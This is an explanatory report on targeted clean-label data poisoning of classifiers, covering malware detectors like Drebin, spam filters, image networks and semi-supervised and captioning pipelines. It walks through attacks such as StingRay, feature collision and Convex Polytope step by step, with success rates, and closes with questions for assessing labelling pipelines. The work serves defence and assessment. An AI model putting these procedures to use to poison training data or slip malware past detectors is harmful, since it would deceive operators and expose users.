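# Targeted poisoning of classifiers when the attacker does not control the labels

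## The attack and the setting in which it arises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training samples so that the trained classifier misclassifies one chosen input, while its other answers stay mostly the same. In many systems, the attacker can supply samples but can't choose their labels, which come from human annotators, antivirus engines or public records.

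For example, a malware author may want a particular detector to classify a malicious Android app as benign. Its engineers retrain the detector from time to time, and to keep the training set current they must keep collecting harmless and malicious files from many sources. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai, 2020) describes this need as an opportunity for attackers. The malware author can publish other apps where the engineers will collect them, but cannot control whether those apps are labeled malicious or benign in the training set. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) built their study of targeted poisoning, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, around this limit, and the definitions below largely follow theirs.

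### Terms and the formal goal

A classifier is a function $h$ that takes an instance, here an app, and returns a label from a fixed set, here malicious or benign. Its input is a list of features. Drebin, a research detector that Suciu and colleagues attacked, uses 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to write to the contact list, whether its code switches on the Wi-Fi, and whether it contains a certain web address. Each app is a point in a feature space with one dimension per feature, and two apps lie close together when they share most entries. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's output changes from one label to the other. A learning algorithm fits this boundary to the training set, a set of labeled instances. The test set holds instances whose labels the algorithm does not have.

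The label oracle is whoever or whatever labels the training instances. For a malware detector this may be VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines; for an image classifier it is usually a person. The target, $t$, is the app that the author wants the detector to accept. Its true class is malicious, the unpoisoned detector classifies it as malicious, and the desired class is benign. The poison samples are the other apps, which the author publishes for the engineers to collect. The same terms apply, with the two classes swapped, when a developer wants the detector to block a competitor's harmless app.

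Let $A$ be the learning algorithm and $S^*$ the training set before the attacker has touched it. Training on $S^*$ gives $h^* = A(S^*)$, and this classifier is right about the target: $h^*(t) = y_t$, where $y_t$ is the true class. The attacker turns $S^*$ into a poisoned set $S$ such that the new classifier $h = A(S)$ satisfies

$$h(t) = y_d, \qquad h(x) = h^*(x) \ \text{for as many other } x \text{ as possible,}$$

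where $y_d$ is the desired class. Suciu and colleagues state the second condition more loosely, as a ratio between the overall performance of the poisoned and the clean classifier (the Performance Drop Ratio). The looser form matters to an assessor, since an average can hold steady while a handful of instances near the target go wrong. Either way the attacker has a practical reason to care about the second condition: a visible fall in accuracy invites the engineers to look for a cause.

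### Three neighbouring attacks

The malware author could instead use evasion, which means rewriting the app until the existing classifier labels it benign. Evasion changes the test input rather than the training process, so it is useless to an attacker who does not control that input, such as the developer in the second example, who cannot edit a competitor's app. The project page for the University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes two other cases: a face recognition gate where staff ask people to take off hats and sunglasses, and an attacker who wants airport security to flag an unsuspecting stranger. Suciu and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the target's features but not change them, even when the attacker owns the target.

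Indiscriminate poisoning corrupts the training set to raise the classifier's overall error rate. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent the SpamBayes filter emails containing about 90,000 common words. Once these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would switch off a filter that made so many errors, whereas an attacker with a single target wants the classifier to stay in use.

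Backdoor attacks are harder to distinguish from targeted attacks, partly because researchers use the terms differently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), reserves "targeted" for attacks on specific clean test samples and "backdoor" for attacks that plant a pattern, the trigger, in the poison samples and later in the test input. Others also call backdoors targeted. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a face recognition system to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person of the attacker's choice. A backdoor attacker therefore needs some control of the input at test time. In a targeted attack as the survey defines it, the test input contains nothing unusual, a property that *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*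 calls "clean-test". An assessor of a malware pipeline has to consider both attacks, because malware authors control their own files and can add a trigger to them. When Shapira and colleagues tested such an attack, the detection rate for the files with the trigger fell from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount of poison.

### Why the attacker cannot simply add the target

The direct way to change the answer on $t$ would be to put $t$ itself into the training set under the label $y_d$. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a malware detector's training data, injecting crafted samples and manipulating labels, and this plan requires both. The malware author can only inject samples. If the author uploads $t$, a competent oracle labels it malicious, and it enters the training set under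 its true class.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) adds malicious samples to a training set and mislabels a fraction $\tau$ of them as benign, to imitate labels that come from another, fallible classifier. At $\tau = 0$, all the added samples are labeled correctly, and the procedure amounts to adversarial training, a standard way to harden a model. At $\tau = 1$, all of them are labeled benign, which makes the poisoning as strong as this setup allows.

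The obvious attack is therefore ruled out only if the oracle labels the target correctly. If the oracle mislabels the target, the attack is possible again, even without the attacker interfering with the labelling. Papers often use "clean-label" to mean both that the attacker does not control the labelling and that every poison sample carries the label the oracle should give it. This report uses the second meaning. An attacker who does not control the labelling can still benefit from the oracle's mistakes, but a clean-label attack does not depend on them.

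### What earlier attacks assumed about labels

Suciu and colleagues write that earlier targeted poisoning attacks required control of the labelling process, and they cite three examples. The claim is more accurate for some of these attacks than for others.

The oldest of the three is the focused attack, which Nelson and colleagues ran on SpamBayes alongside the indiscriminate one. A contractor wants to keep a rival's bid out of a customer's inbox, and so sends the customer spam that contains words the bid is likely to use: company names, products, employees. SpamBayes scores each word $w$ by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail ("ham"):

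$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w) + r_H(w)}$$

Here $r_S(w)$ is the share of the training set's spam emails that contain the word, and $r_H(w)$ is the same share for its ham emails. Suppose an inbox holds 2,500 of each kind, and a product name occurs in 20 ham emails and 5 spam emails. Its score is 0.2. If the attacker adds 300 spam emails that all contain the name, the score rises to about 0.93, before SpamBayes applies some smoothing. An attacker who does this for enough of the bid's words sends the bid to the spam folder. In the experiments, with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets, either to spam or to "unsure". With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

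Nelson and colleagues describe an attack in which nobody tampers with the labels. They assume that the attack emails always enter training as spam, and argue that a user labelling them by hand would agree, since the emails "genuinely are spam". This was a clean-label attack ten years before the term was in use, although the experiments fixed the label rather than having people assign it.

The criticism does apply to the opposite attack, in which the attacker wants spam to reach the inbox. Anyone can produce real spam, but this attacker would need poison emails that are labeled as ham in the training data. Nelson and colleagues note that such emails could make attacks more powerful, but do not pursue them. A malware author faces the same difficulty, since getting malware classified as benign requires poison samples that are labeled benign despite sharing some of the malware's features.

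Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, generated false patient data and tested it on six learning algorithms and five health datasets. Suciu and colleagues classify this as an attack that needs label control. It also differs from the present problem because its targeted errors push results towards a specific class instead of singling out one patient.

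Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the labels. They define a poisoning sample as an input and its label, both created by the attacker, whom they imagine as an insider or intruder in the data collection team. With that control, the attacker needs very few samples. Five among roughly 600,000 were enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a single image, and around 50 produced one triggered by a pattern, with a success rate above 90%.

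A fourth attack leaves the labels unchanged. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated how a small change to one training point would alter the loss, a measure of error, on one test point, and turned this method into an attack. Their classifier told dogs from fish. It had 1,800 training images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they altered one training image, kept its label, and retrained the top layer of the network. The prediction flipped in 335 cases, or 57%. Altering two images raised this to 77%, and altering ten flipped every prediction but one. In the slides for their conference talk, Suciu and colleagues cite this paper as an example of adversarial control over the labelling function, which does not fit the experiment because it changed no labels. The attack does require knowledge of the model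 and write access to images already in the training set. The alterations were so small that they vanish when pixel values are rounded to 8 bits, so they would not survive being saved as an ordinary image file, and an outsider who can only upload pictures could not use them.

Two 2018 papers from the University of Maryland start from the assumption that the attacker does not control the labels. The page for *Poison Frogs!*, from April, shows pictures of fish that a network classifies as dogs after training on one additional picture of a dog, which is correctly labelled and looks harmless. It also lists ways an outsider's data can enter a training set, including through an image left on the web for a scraper to find and through services that accept samples from unverified users. In August, Suciu and colleagues presented their attack, StingRay, at the USENIX Security Symposium. StingRay copies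 a few of the target's features into ordinary instances of the desired class, and they tested it on four applications with quite different oracles.

### Three weaknesses, and the questions they leave

Suciu and colleagues found these weaknesses in the earlier targeted attacks:

1. The attacker needs control of the labels.
2. The poison samples may stand out from the rest of the training set, which lets a defence find them.
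3. The attack harms other instances of the target's true class, because a boundary that moves far enough to take in the target may take in its neighbours too.

As an account of earlier work, the list is too harsh, and not only on the first point. Nelson and colleagues built a defence that discards harmful training emails, but it could not distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam. The changes to Koh and Liang's images were invisible to the eye, but in the network's last feature layer the images had moved about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class, so a defender who checks that layer might catch them. There is little earlier evidence on the third point. Nelson and colleagues reported the focused attack's effect only on the target emails. Koh and Liang found that changing one training image could flip the classification of 16 of 30 pictures of the same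 dog, but the attack targeted all 30.

The list is more useful as a specification, because fixing one weakness tends to worsen another. A poison sample that includes more of the target's features shifts the decision boundary more, but it is also more likely to look odd or receive a label the attacker doesn't want. Someone assessing a training pipeline can work through the consequences as an ordered series of questions, since an early answer may settle the case. If no outsider can add or alter a training sample, success rates measured elsewhere don't matter.

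1. Who or what assigns the labels, and which samples could an outsider get into the training set under the desired class?
2. How could samples with correct labels change this kind of classifier's answer on one instance?
3. What would the attacker have to know about the features, the algorithm and the training data, and which features could the attacker change?
4. How often does the attack succeed under those limits?
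5. Which other instances go wrong along with the target?
6. Can the defender find the poison samples, or weaken their effect without finding them?
7. What can the defender prove about the pipeline's exposure, and about the most damage a given number of poison samples could do?

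## Who assigns the labels, and what that allows

When the malware author uses StingRay, they make each poison sample by adding some of the target's features to a harmless app, called the base instance. The attack works only if the oracle still labels the altered app benign. If the oracle labels it malicious, the app enters the training set as further evidence that the target's features belong to malware, and the detector becomes harder to fool. An attacker who cannot choose labels therefore has to predict them, and how well that works depends on who or what assigns them.

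### Antivirus engines

Drebin's labels came from ten antivirus engines on VirusTotal, and an app counted as malicious if at least two of them detected it. An outsider cannot control what the engines detect, but decides what goes into the file and can submit it to VirusTotal to see the result before releasing it anywhere else. The two-detection rule favours attackers who need their poison samples labelled malicious. A developer who wants a competitor's app blocked needs only two engines to detect each sample, while a malware author, who needs benign labels, must get each sample past at least nine of the ten.

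Suciu and colleagues tested how often a poison app would keep the benign label. They took benign apps and added ten of a target's features to each app's manifest, the file that declares an Android app's permissions and components. They then repackaged the apps, submitted them to VirusTotal and applied Drebin's rule.

| Stage | Apps |
|---|---|
| Planned, for 549 targets | 25,482 |
| Could not be built | 5,850 |
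| Submitted to VirusTotal | 19,632 |
| Set aside: original app now labeled malicious | 7,785 |
| Original app still labeled benign | 11,847 |
| Of these, altered app labeled benign | 10,536 |
| Of these, altered app labeled malicious | 1,311 |

Suciu and colleagues report a result of 89%, or 10,536 of 11,847 apps. Their conference slides describe this as 89% of "the 19,000 crafted apps", but 10,536 is about 54% of the apps they submitted. The 89% measures how often a harmless app keeps its label after the alteration, while the 54% is closer to what an attacker would get by choosing base apps from an old list without checking whether the engines still label them benign.

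Drebin's data set listed the originals of the 7,785 apps in the gap as benign, but Suciu and colleagues think that antivirus products probably began detecting them later. Antivirus labels can change over time, so if the engineers look up every label again before retraining, some poison samples that were first labeled benign will be labeled malicious.

The 1,311 altered apps labeled malicious would work against the attacker, since each associates ten of the target's features with malware. The plan allowed for about 46 apps per target, so at a rate of 11%, roughly five of them would have this effect. Suciu and colleagues assume that the attacker releases every app, including those five, without consulting the oracle. An attacker who consulted it first could leave them out. Copying fewer than ten features should also reduce the number of detections. The counts combine the effects of adding features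 and repackaging, so the features alone may change fewer than 11% of the labels.

A record in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case in which someone uploaded samples to VirusTotal that engines mislabeled. The record, credited to McAfee's threat researchers, says the uploads all had the same compile time. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants of a ransomware file. Some variants would not execute, yet they still received the label of the original ransomware family. An outsider can evidently obtain malicious labels in bulk for harmless files. This helps an attacker who wants false alarms, but not a malware author who needs malicious files to be labeled benign. The case also leaves open whether the files caused errors in any classifier trained on them.

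### Human annotators

For image classifiers, Suciu and colleagues assume the labeling oracle is usually a consensus of human analysts. The attacker controls what the analysts see. If a poison image of a cat contains a visible trace of the dog the attacker is targeting, the analysts may label it a dog or discard it.

To keep the desired label, Suciu and colleagues limited how much of an image they would alter. They cite a user study as showing that people still label an image correctly when up to 14% of its pixels have changed. In that study, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, classified handwritten digits. They classified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They also classified 1,707 samples in which an attack algorithm had switched some pixels to full brightness. They were right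 90% of the time when the algorithm had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of the time above that threshold.

Suciu and colleagues then write that they measure the change as the $l_\infty$ distance and discard any poison image above 0.14. This is a different quantity. Take a base image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, each with $n$ pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The user study concerns the share of pixels that differ:

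$$\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\}\bigr| \le 0.14$$

The $l_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le 0.14$$

The limit from the user study restricts how many pixels can change but not by how much, whereas the $l_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change by up to 14% of the brightness range. Overlaying the target on the whole base image at 14% strength would satisfy the $l_\infty$ limit but violate the user study's limit, because it would change almost every pixel. The user study therefore does not support the bound as written. Even in the right units, the support would be weak, because white digits on a black background are a poor guide to how people judge photographs of animals and vehicles.

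The argument has a flaw, but it probably does little damage to the results. Elsewhere in the paper the perturbation limit is a much tighter 3.5%, which corresponds to fewer than 110 altered pixels on average. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each has 1,024 pixels, so 110 pixels is 10.7% of the image, which is within the range that the user study found tolerable. (Each image has 3,072 colour values, and 3.5% of those is about 108, which suggests that in practice Suciu and colleagues were counting changed values.) Having people label the poison images would be the direct test, and a bound is only a substitute for it. This bound still allows some labelling errors. The 90% rate of correct labels is below the 95.3% for clean digits, and with a 10% error rate an attacker using 64 poison images would lose about six of them. A consensus of several analysts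 should make fewer mistakes than single workers do.

Hurried annotators are harder to predict. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that image changes which mislead several vision models also influence people who see the images only briefly. StingRay's changes move an image closer to the target in the network's internal representation. If such a change swayed an annotator at all, it would most likely be towards the target's true class, which would work against the attacker. This is a guess, because the experiment did not use poison images.

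### Public records

Some labels record events in the world, and nobody looks at the features to assign them. Suciu and colleagues attacked a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. Its label depends on whether a proof-of-concept exploit is publicly available, which was true of 268 of the 4,140 vulnerabilities in the data set. Its 72 features come from vulnerability databases, which outsiders cannot add to, and from Twitter, where anyone can post. The attacker picks vulnerabilities with no known exploit and tweets about them in the words people normally use about the target vulnerability. The labels do not change, because tweeting about a vulnerability does not create an exploit for it.

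This oracle gives the attacker more freedom than an antivirus engine or an annotator does, because the label doesn't depend on how closely the tweets resemble the target's. The attacker gets an unwanted label only if somebody publishes an exploit for one of the chosen vulnerabilities. The case also shows that a pipeline that accepts no samples from outsiders can still be poisoned if outsiders can change the features of samples it already has.

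A second system predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Its labels come from the Data Breach Investigations Reports, which cover 382 of its 2,292 instances, and its features include misconfigured servers and appearances on blacklists of malicious addresses. Suciu and colleagues consider two ways to alter those features for organisations with no reported breach. The attacker can tamper with a blacklist, which leaves the labels unchanged, or break into the organisations and misuse their servers. The break-in is itself a breach, so if someone reports it, the organisation's label changes to breached, which the attacker does not want.

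Attackers can similarly exploit web captions, because the picture at a web address can change after somebody has captioned it. Large image data sets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains on them downloads the pictures later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) assumes an attacker who cannot change the captions, but can find suitable ones whose image domains are for sale, buy the domains, and replace the pictures. The experiment simulated this on a local copy of the data, with a budget of $1,000 for domains. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data set, changed the trained model's answer on the targeted image in 60% of attempts. Each caption may have matched its original picture, in which case checking the captions before the replacement would have found nothing wrong.

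### Models that label data for other models

In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labeled samples and many unlabeled ones. During training it assigns each unlabeled sample a provisional label, called a pseudo-label, and then learns from that label as if a person had supplied it.

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an outsider who can only add unlabeled images can exploit the model's own labeling. A single image placed near the decision boundary achieves nothing, because the model gives it the correct pseudo-label. The attack therefore adds a series of images that gradually changes from a labeled example of the desired class into the target. The model learns the labeled example early in training, then extends its label to the next image in the series, and so on until it reaches the target. The training set then contains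 a copy of the target labeled as the desired class, which a competent oracle would have prevented by labeling the copy correctly.

Across three image data sets and three recent training methods, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts when the poison made up 0.1% of the unlabeled data, and in 91% at 0.5%. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images. Accuracy on other images did not fall. Older training methods, which were much less accurate, were rarely vulnerable. Carlini suggests that the better methods extract more from the unlabeled data, including the part an attacker supplied. More labeled images helped with some methods. On CIFAR-10, increasing them from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's successes against MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but successes against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight. Eight attempts are too few to interpret small differences, but the contrast between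 these two methods is hard to attribute to chance.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows at least one image in the labeled set. Without that knowledge, and with 1% of the data poisoned, the model assigned the target to the attacker's chosen class in about half of the attempts. It misclassified the target in every attempt, often into a class the attacker had not chosen.

Human review would stop most of this poisoning, but as Carlini points out, reviewing all the data defeats the purpose of using unlabeled data, which is to avoid paying for labels. A cheaper defense is for people to discard images that look wrong. Carlini anticipated this defense and used a generative network to make the intermediate images look more natural. The attack then succeeded in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the data poisoned.

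Developers also use trained models, especially ones that process both images and text, to label or caption training data. An attacker can manipulate these annotators through the image itself. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, altered seven of the 577 patches into which captioning models divide an image, about 1.2% of it, and obtained a caption of the attacker's choice in 94–96% of cases. A person would presumably still describe the rest of the picture. The attacker may not need access to the annotator. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) argues that images altered using a known open-source model can be used against any system with the same architecture or vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers. If so, an attacker targeting a pipeline that labels images with a popular open model could test altered images on their own copy first.

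An attacker can also poison the annotator's own training data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes earlier work that poisoned captioning models to influence the text-to-image models trained on their captions. All of this evidence concerns the annotators. Parekh measured captions, and a wrong caption could plausibly lead a classifier to fail on one chosen image, but that needs its own test. The attack would fail if the attacker could not guess the annotator's components, or if the pipeline added a second annotator built differently and held back samples on which the two disagreed.

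### What counts as a clean label

Carlini's attacker does not assign any labels, but the attack works by causing wrong ones. In *Shadowcast* (2024), an attack on vision-language models, the attacker by contrast writes the captions, with the help of a language model, and makes sure that they match the pictures. A label is therefore clean if it is correct, regardless of who assigned it, and researchers have defined correctness in at least three ways.

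The strictest definition comes from theory. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, assume a true labelling function $h^*$ that gives every possible instance its correct label. An attack is clean-label if every sample $(x, y)$ that the attacker adds satisfies

$$y = h^*(x).$$

The samples need not look natural, and most of their analysis sets no limit on how many the attacker may add. They also assume that $h^*$ is among the rules the learning algorithm can choose from. They write that it is unclear how best to define "clean-label" when no available rule fits all the data. Many real labelling tasks are like this, since antivirus engines label the same app differently and two annotators can reasonably disagree about a blurred photograph. The definition is precise enough for proofs, but an assessor rarely has $h^*$ to check labels against.

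Papers on image classifiers usually rely on changes too small for people to see, so the original label should still apply. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this a proxy for whether a human would assign the same label, which is what researchers want to know. The proxy doesn't work outside images. Adding the word "no" to a sentence is a tiny edit that can reverse its meaning. For Android apps, visibility doesn't matter, since nobody labels an app by how its manifest entries look.

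Fendley and colleagues propose to measure the property by degrees, with a score they call human label disagreement. The formula they print adds 1 for each poison sample whose label matches the one a human would give, so it counts agreement, the opposite of what the name promises. The total also grows with the number of samples. A version that does what the name suggests would be

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in P} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,y \neq y_{\text{human}}(x)\,\bigr],$$

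where $P$ is the set of poison samples and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ. The obstacle is cost, because somebody has to label the samples by hand.

This is the most useful of the three for an assessor, and it works with any oracle in place of the human. In the VirusTotal experiment, the oracle's label differed from the one the attacker wanted for 1,311 altered apps, 11% of those whose originals were still benign. The alteration added declarations to the apps' manifests and left their code alone, so on most views "benign" was still the right label, but the oracle's mistake helped the defender.

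### Questions to ask about a labelling process

1. **What is the rule for each class?** A threshold such as two detections out of ten makes one label easier to obtain than the other. So does a default, for example treating every app that no engine has flagged as benign.
2. **Can an outsider consult the oracle first?** A public scanning service or an open model lets the attacker discard samples that would get the wrong label. Annotators who work in private do not.
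3. **When does the oracle assign the label, and does anyone check it again?** Later checks can turn poison samples against the attacker, as happened to the originals of 7,785 apps.
4. **Is the content at training time the content that the oracle labeled?** If the pipeline stores a web address and a caption, it needs some way to detect that the file behind the address has changed.
5. **Which features can change without affecting the label?** Where the label records an outside event, the answer may be all the features an outsider can reach.
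6. **Does any model's output become a training label?** If so, the assessor needs to know whether people correct those labels or only remove images that look strange.
7. **What happens when annotators or engines disagree?** Poison samples that resemble two classes are more likely than ordinary ones to cause disagreement, so a majority vote may discard a useful warning.
8. **How often does an independent check of outsiders' samples disagree with the stored label?** A high rate points to mislabeled poison. A low rate is weaker evidence of safety, because StingRay's samples are meant to pass such a check.

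## How correctly labelled samples change one prediction

A learning algorithm treats the label on a training sample as evidence about every feature of that sample. Suppose a malware author publishes a flashlight app that also asks to read the phone's contacts. The app is harmless, so "benign" is the right label. But the algorithm cannot identify which features made the app harmless, so it treats the contacts permission as some evidence that an app is benign. One such app has almost no effect, but dozens of correctly labelled apps, each sharing a few different features with the target malware, can lead the detector to associate most of the target's features with benign apps.

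The effect is easy to follow in Drebin because it uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives every feature a weight and classifies an app as malicious if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that a target app has 50 features and a total of 2 above the threshold. The poison samples can get it classified as benign by lowering each of the 50 weights by slightly more than 0.04, without reversing any single weight. Another malicious app that shares five of those features loses only about 0.2 from its total, so it will usually still be classified as malicious.

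### StingRay step by step

Suciu and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that works with several types of classifier. The attacker starts by using whatever labelled apps they have to train their own classifier, called a surrogate model, which stands in for the engineers' detector.

1. The attacker picks a base instance at random from the benign apps within a set distance of the target. For Drebin, the distance between two apps is the number of features on which they differ. A nearby app already resembles the target, so its altered version is less likely to stand out.
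2. The attacker copies a random selection of the target's features into the base instance. The number copied is the target resemblance, which was ten for Drebin. The selection differs from sample to sample and need not include the most suspicious features. In one example the target can write to the contact list and switch on the Wi-Fi, but the poison app shares only its permission to check the Wi-Fi's state.
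3. The attacker estimates the sample's negative impact, the harm it does to a classifier, by training with and without it. If the harm exceeds a limit, the attacker discards the sample.
4. The attacker adds the sample to those already kept, retrains the surrogate model and checks whether it now classifies the target as benign.
5. The attacker repeats these steps until the target has changed class and a minimum number of samples exists, or until the poison budget runs out. The minimum provides spares in case the engineers filter some samples out. The budget for Drebin was 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set.
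6. The attacker computes the PDR on the surrogate model, and abandons the attack if overall performance has fallen too far or the target has not changed class.

The third step removes some of the samples that would help the attack most. A sample with a high negative impact may move the boundary far, but a defence that tests training samples one at a time would also find it first, so the attacker uses many weak samples instead. Suciu and colleagues describe negative impact inconsistently, as harm to performance on the attacker's own training samples in the main text and as harm to the prediction on the target in the appendix.

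Successful attacks on Drebin used 77 poison samples on average. If each sample copies 10 of the invented target's 50 features at random, each feature will appear in about 15 benign-labelled apps on average (77 × 10 / 50 = 15.4), and most will appear in between 12 and 19.

In a training set of tens of thousands, fifteen apps are too few to affect how the classifier treats a common permission, but they matter for rare features. Suppose a web address occurs in 20 malicious training apps and no benign ones, which makes it a perfect sign of malware. After the attacker adds 15 benign apps that contain the address, 15 of the 35 apps with it are benign. Drebin probably has many such features, since it treats each web address in an app's code as a separate feature.

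The figure of 77 is a mean. The median was 50 in all eleven Drebin experiments, which suggests that the attack had a fixed minimum of about 50 samples and may sometimes have needed fewer. The figures also match those of a run in which Suciu and colleagues had switched off the filter in the third step, so the attack might need more samples with the filter on. About half of all attempts failed, mostly because they used up the budget. For a target with 50 features, that budget would put each feature into 85 benign apps. Some targets may lie too far from the boundary, but what makes a target hard to move is an open question in that work.

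### Copying features that a network computes for itself

A neural network that classifies images computes its own features instead of reading them from a list, such as an app's permissions. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, and the last layer is usually a linear classifier much like Drebin's. Two images that look different to a person can have similar computed features. A poison image can therefore stay close to its base instance in pixels, which is what an annotator sees, while its computed features move towards the target's.

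For images, StingRay changed the pixels that most reduced the distance between the poison image and the target in the network's third hidden layer. Using an earlier layer would have made the poison more likely to work on other networks, but would have required larger changes to the image. Suciu and colleagues then updated an already trained network with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poison. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, object that an attacker may not be able to fill 12.5% or more of every batch. The objection is fair for an outsider who leaves pictures on the web, since the engineers decide how to mix those pictures with the other training data. The attack in *Poison Frogs!* assumes no control over batches, and its poison makes up less than 0.1% of the training data. It does assume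 that the attacker knows the network and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Feature collision

Let $f(x)$ be the features of an image $x$ in the layer just below the final one, $t$ the target and $b$ a base instance of the desired class. Shafahi and colleagues compute the poison image as

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is small when the poison has almost the same features as the target, which is called a "collision". The second is small when the poison looks like the base instance, so that an annotator gives it the desired class. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The algorithm alternates between small changes that bring the poison's features closer to the target's and small corrections back towards the base image.

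The attack works best against transfer learning, in which engineers take a network that someone else has trained, keep its lower layers fixed as a feature extractor, and train only a new final layer for their own task. Because the lower layers don't change, the poison's features stay where the attacker put them, next to the target's. Training has to place the final layer's boundary so that the poison falls in the class the attacker wants, and the target usually ends up on the same side because its features are almost the same.

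Shafahi and colleagues tested correctly labelled poison images on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task. They made one poison image for each of 1,099 targets and retrained the final layer each time. The retrained classifiers misclassified every target, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees.

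They acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not typical. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poison. With far more training images than weights, the layer might have misclassified the poison and left the target's classification unchanged.

Retraining the whole network removes the main condition for the attack, because it changes $f$. The poison shares the target's features only because of a flaw in how the lower layers process the image. A poison that still looks like a frog to a person, for example, is also labelled as a frog, so training on it pushes the network to correct the flaw. Shafahi and colleagues observed this with a single poison frog and a target aeroplane. After retraining, the frog had moved back among the other frogs in feature space, the aeroplane had stayed among the aeroplanes,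 and the decision boundary had barely moved.

They made the attack work again by combining the collision with two further measures. Each base image received a faint overlay of the target,

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b ,$$

with an opacity $\gamma$ of up to 30%, so that the poison and the target shared some content that the network could not easily learn to separate. They also used about 50 poison images, each from a different base instance. About 60% of attacks on pictures of birds then succeeded in turning the bird into a dog. The boundary again hardly moved, but this time the target's own features shifted into the desired class. When they removed the overlay, the collision or the variety of base images, the example attack failed. Fifty poisons from one base image failed because training on many altered versions of the same picture makes a network more robust to such alterations.

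These experiments started from a trained network and retrained all of its layers for ten rounds. Training from random initial parameters is harder for the attacker, because there is not yet a feature extractor that could give the poison and the target similar features.

### Surrounding the target instead of hitting it

A collision also requires the attacker to know the feature extractor. Two networks trained on the same images usually compute different features, so a poison that is close to the target in one network's feature space may not be close in the other's. To make a poison work across networks, an attacker can seek a collision in several surrogate models at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that this constrains each poison image so much that the target starts to show in it. When they attacked a picture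 of a fish with pictures of hooks, one poison image showed the fish's tail and another almost a whole fish.

Their alternative, Convex Polytope, places several poison images around the target. If a linear classifier puts two points in the same class, it also puts every point on the line between them in that class, because the score of such a point for each class is a weighted average of theirs. The same is true of the region that a larger set of points encloses, called its convex hull. Zhu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier that puts all the poison points in one class will also put the target there if and only if the target lies in the convex hull of the poison points. The poison images can therefore be much further from the target than a collision would allow.

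For $m$ surrogate feature extractors $f_i$ and $k$ poison images $p_j$ with base images $b_j$, the attack minimises, apart from a constant factor,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\| f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j) \bigr\|^2}{\| f_i(t) \|^2}
\quad \text{with } c_j^{(i)} \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j} c_j^{(i)} = 1,\ \ \| p_j - b_j \|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The weighted sum is a point inside the hull, so the objective reaches zero when the target lies inside the hull in every surrogate. The last condition limits the change to any one pixel value. Zhu and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random parts of each surrogate at every step and made a few networks behave like many slightly different ones.

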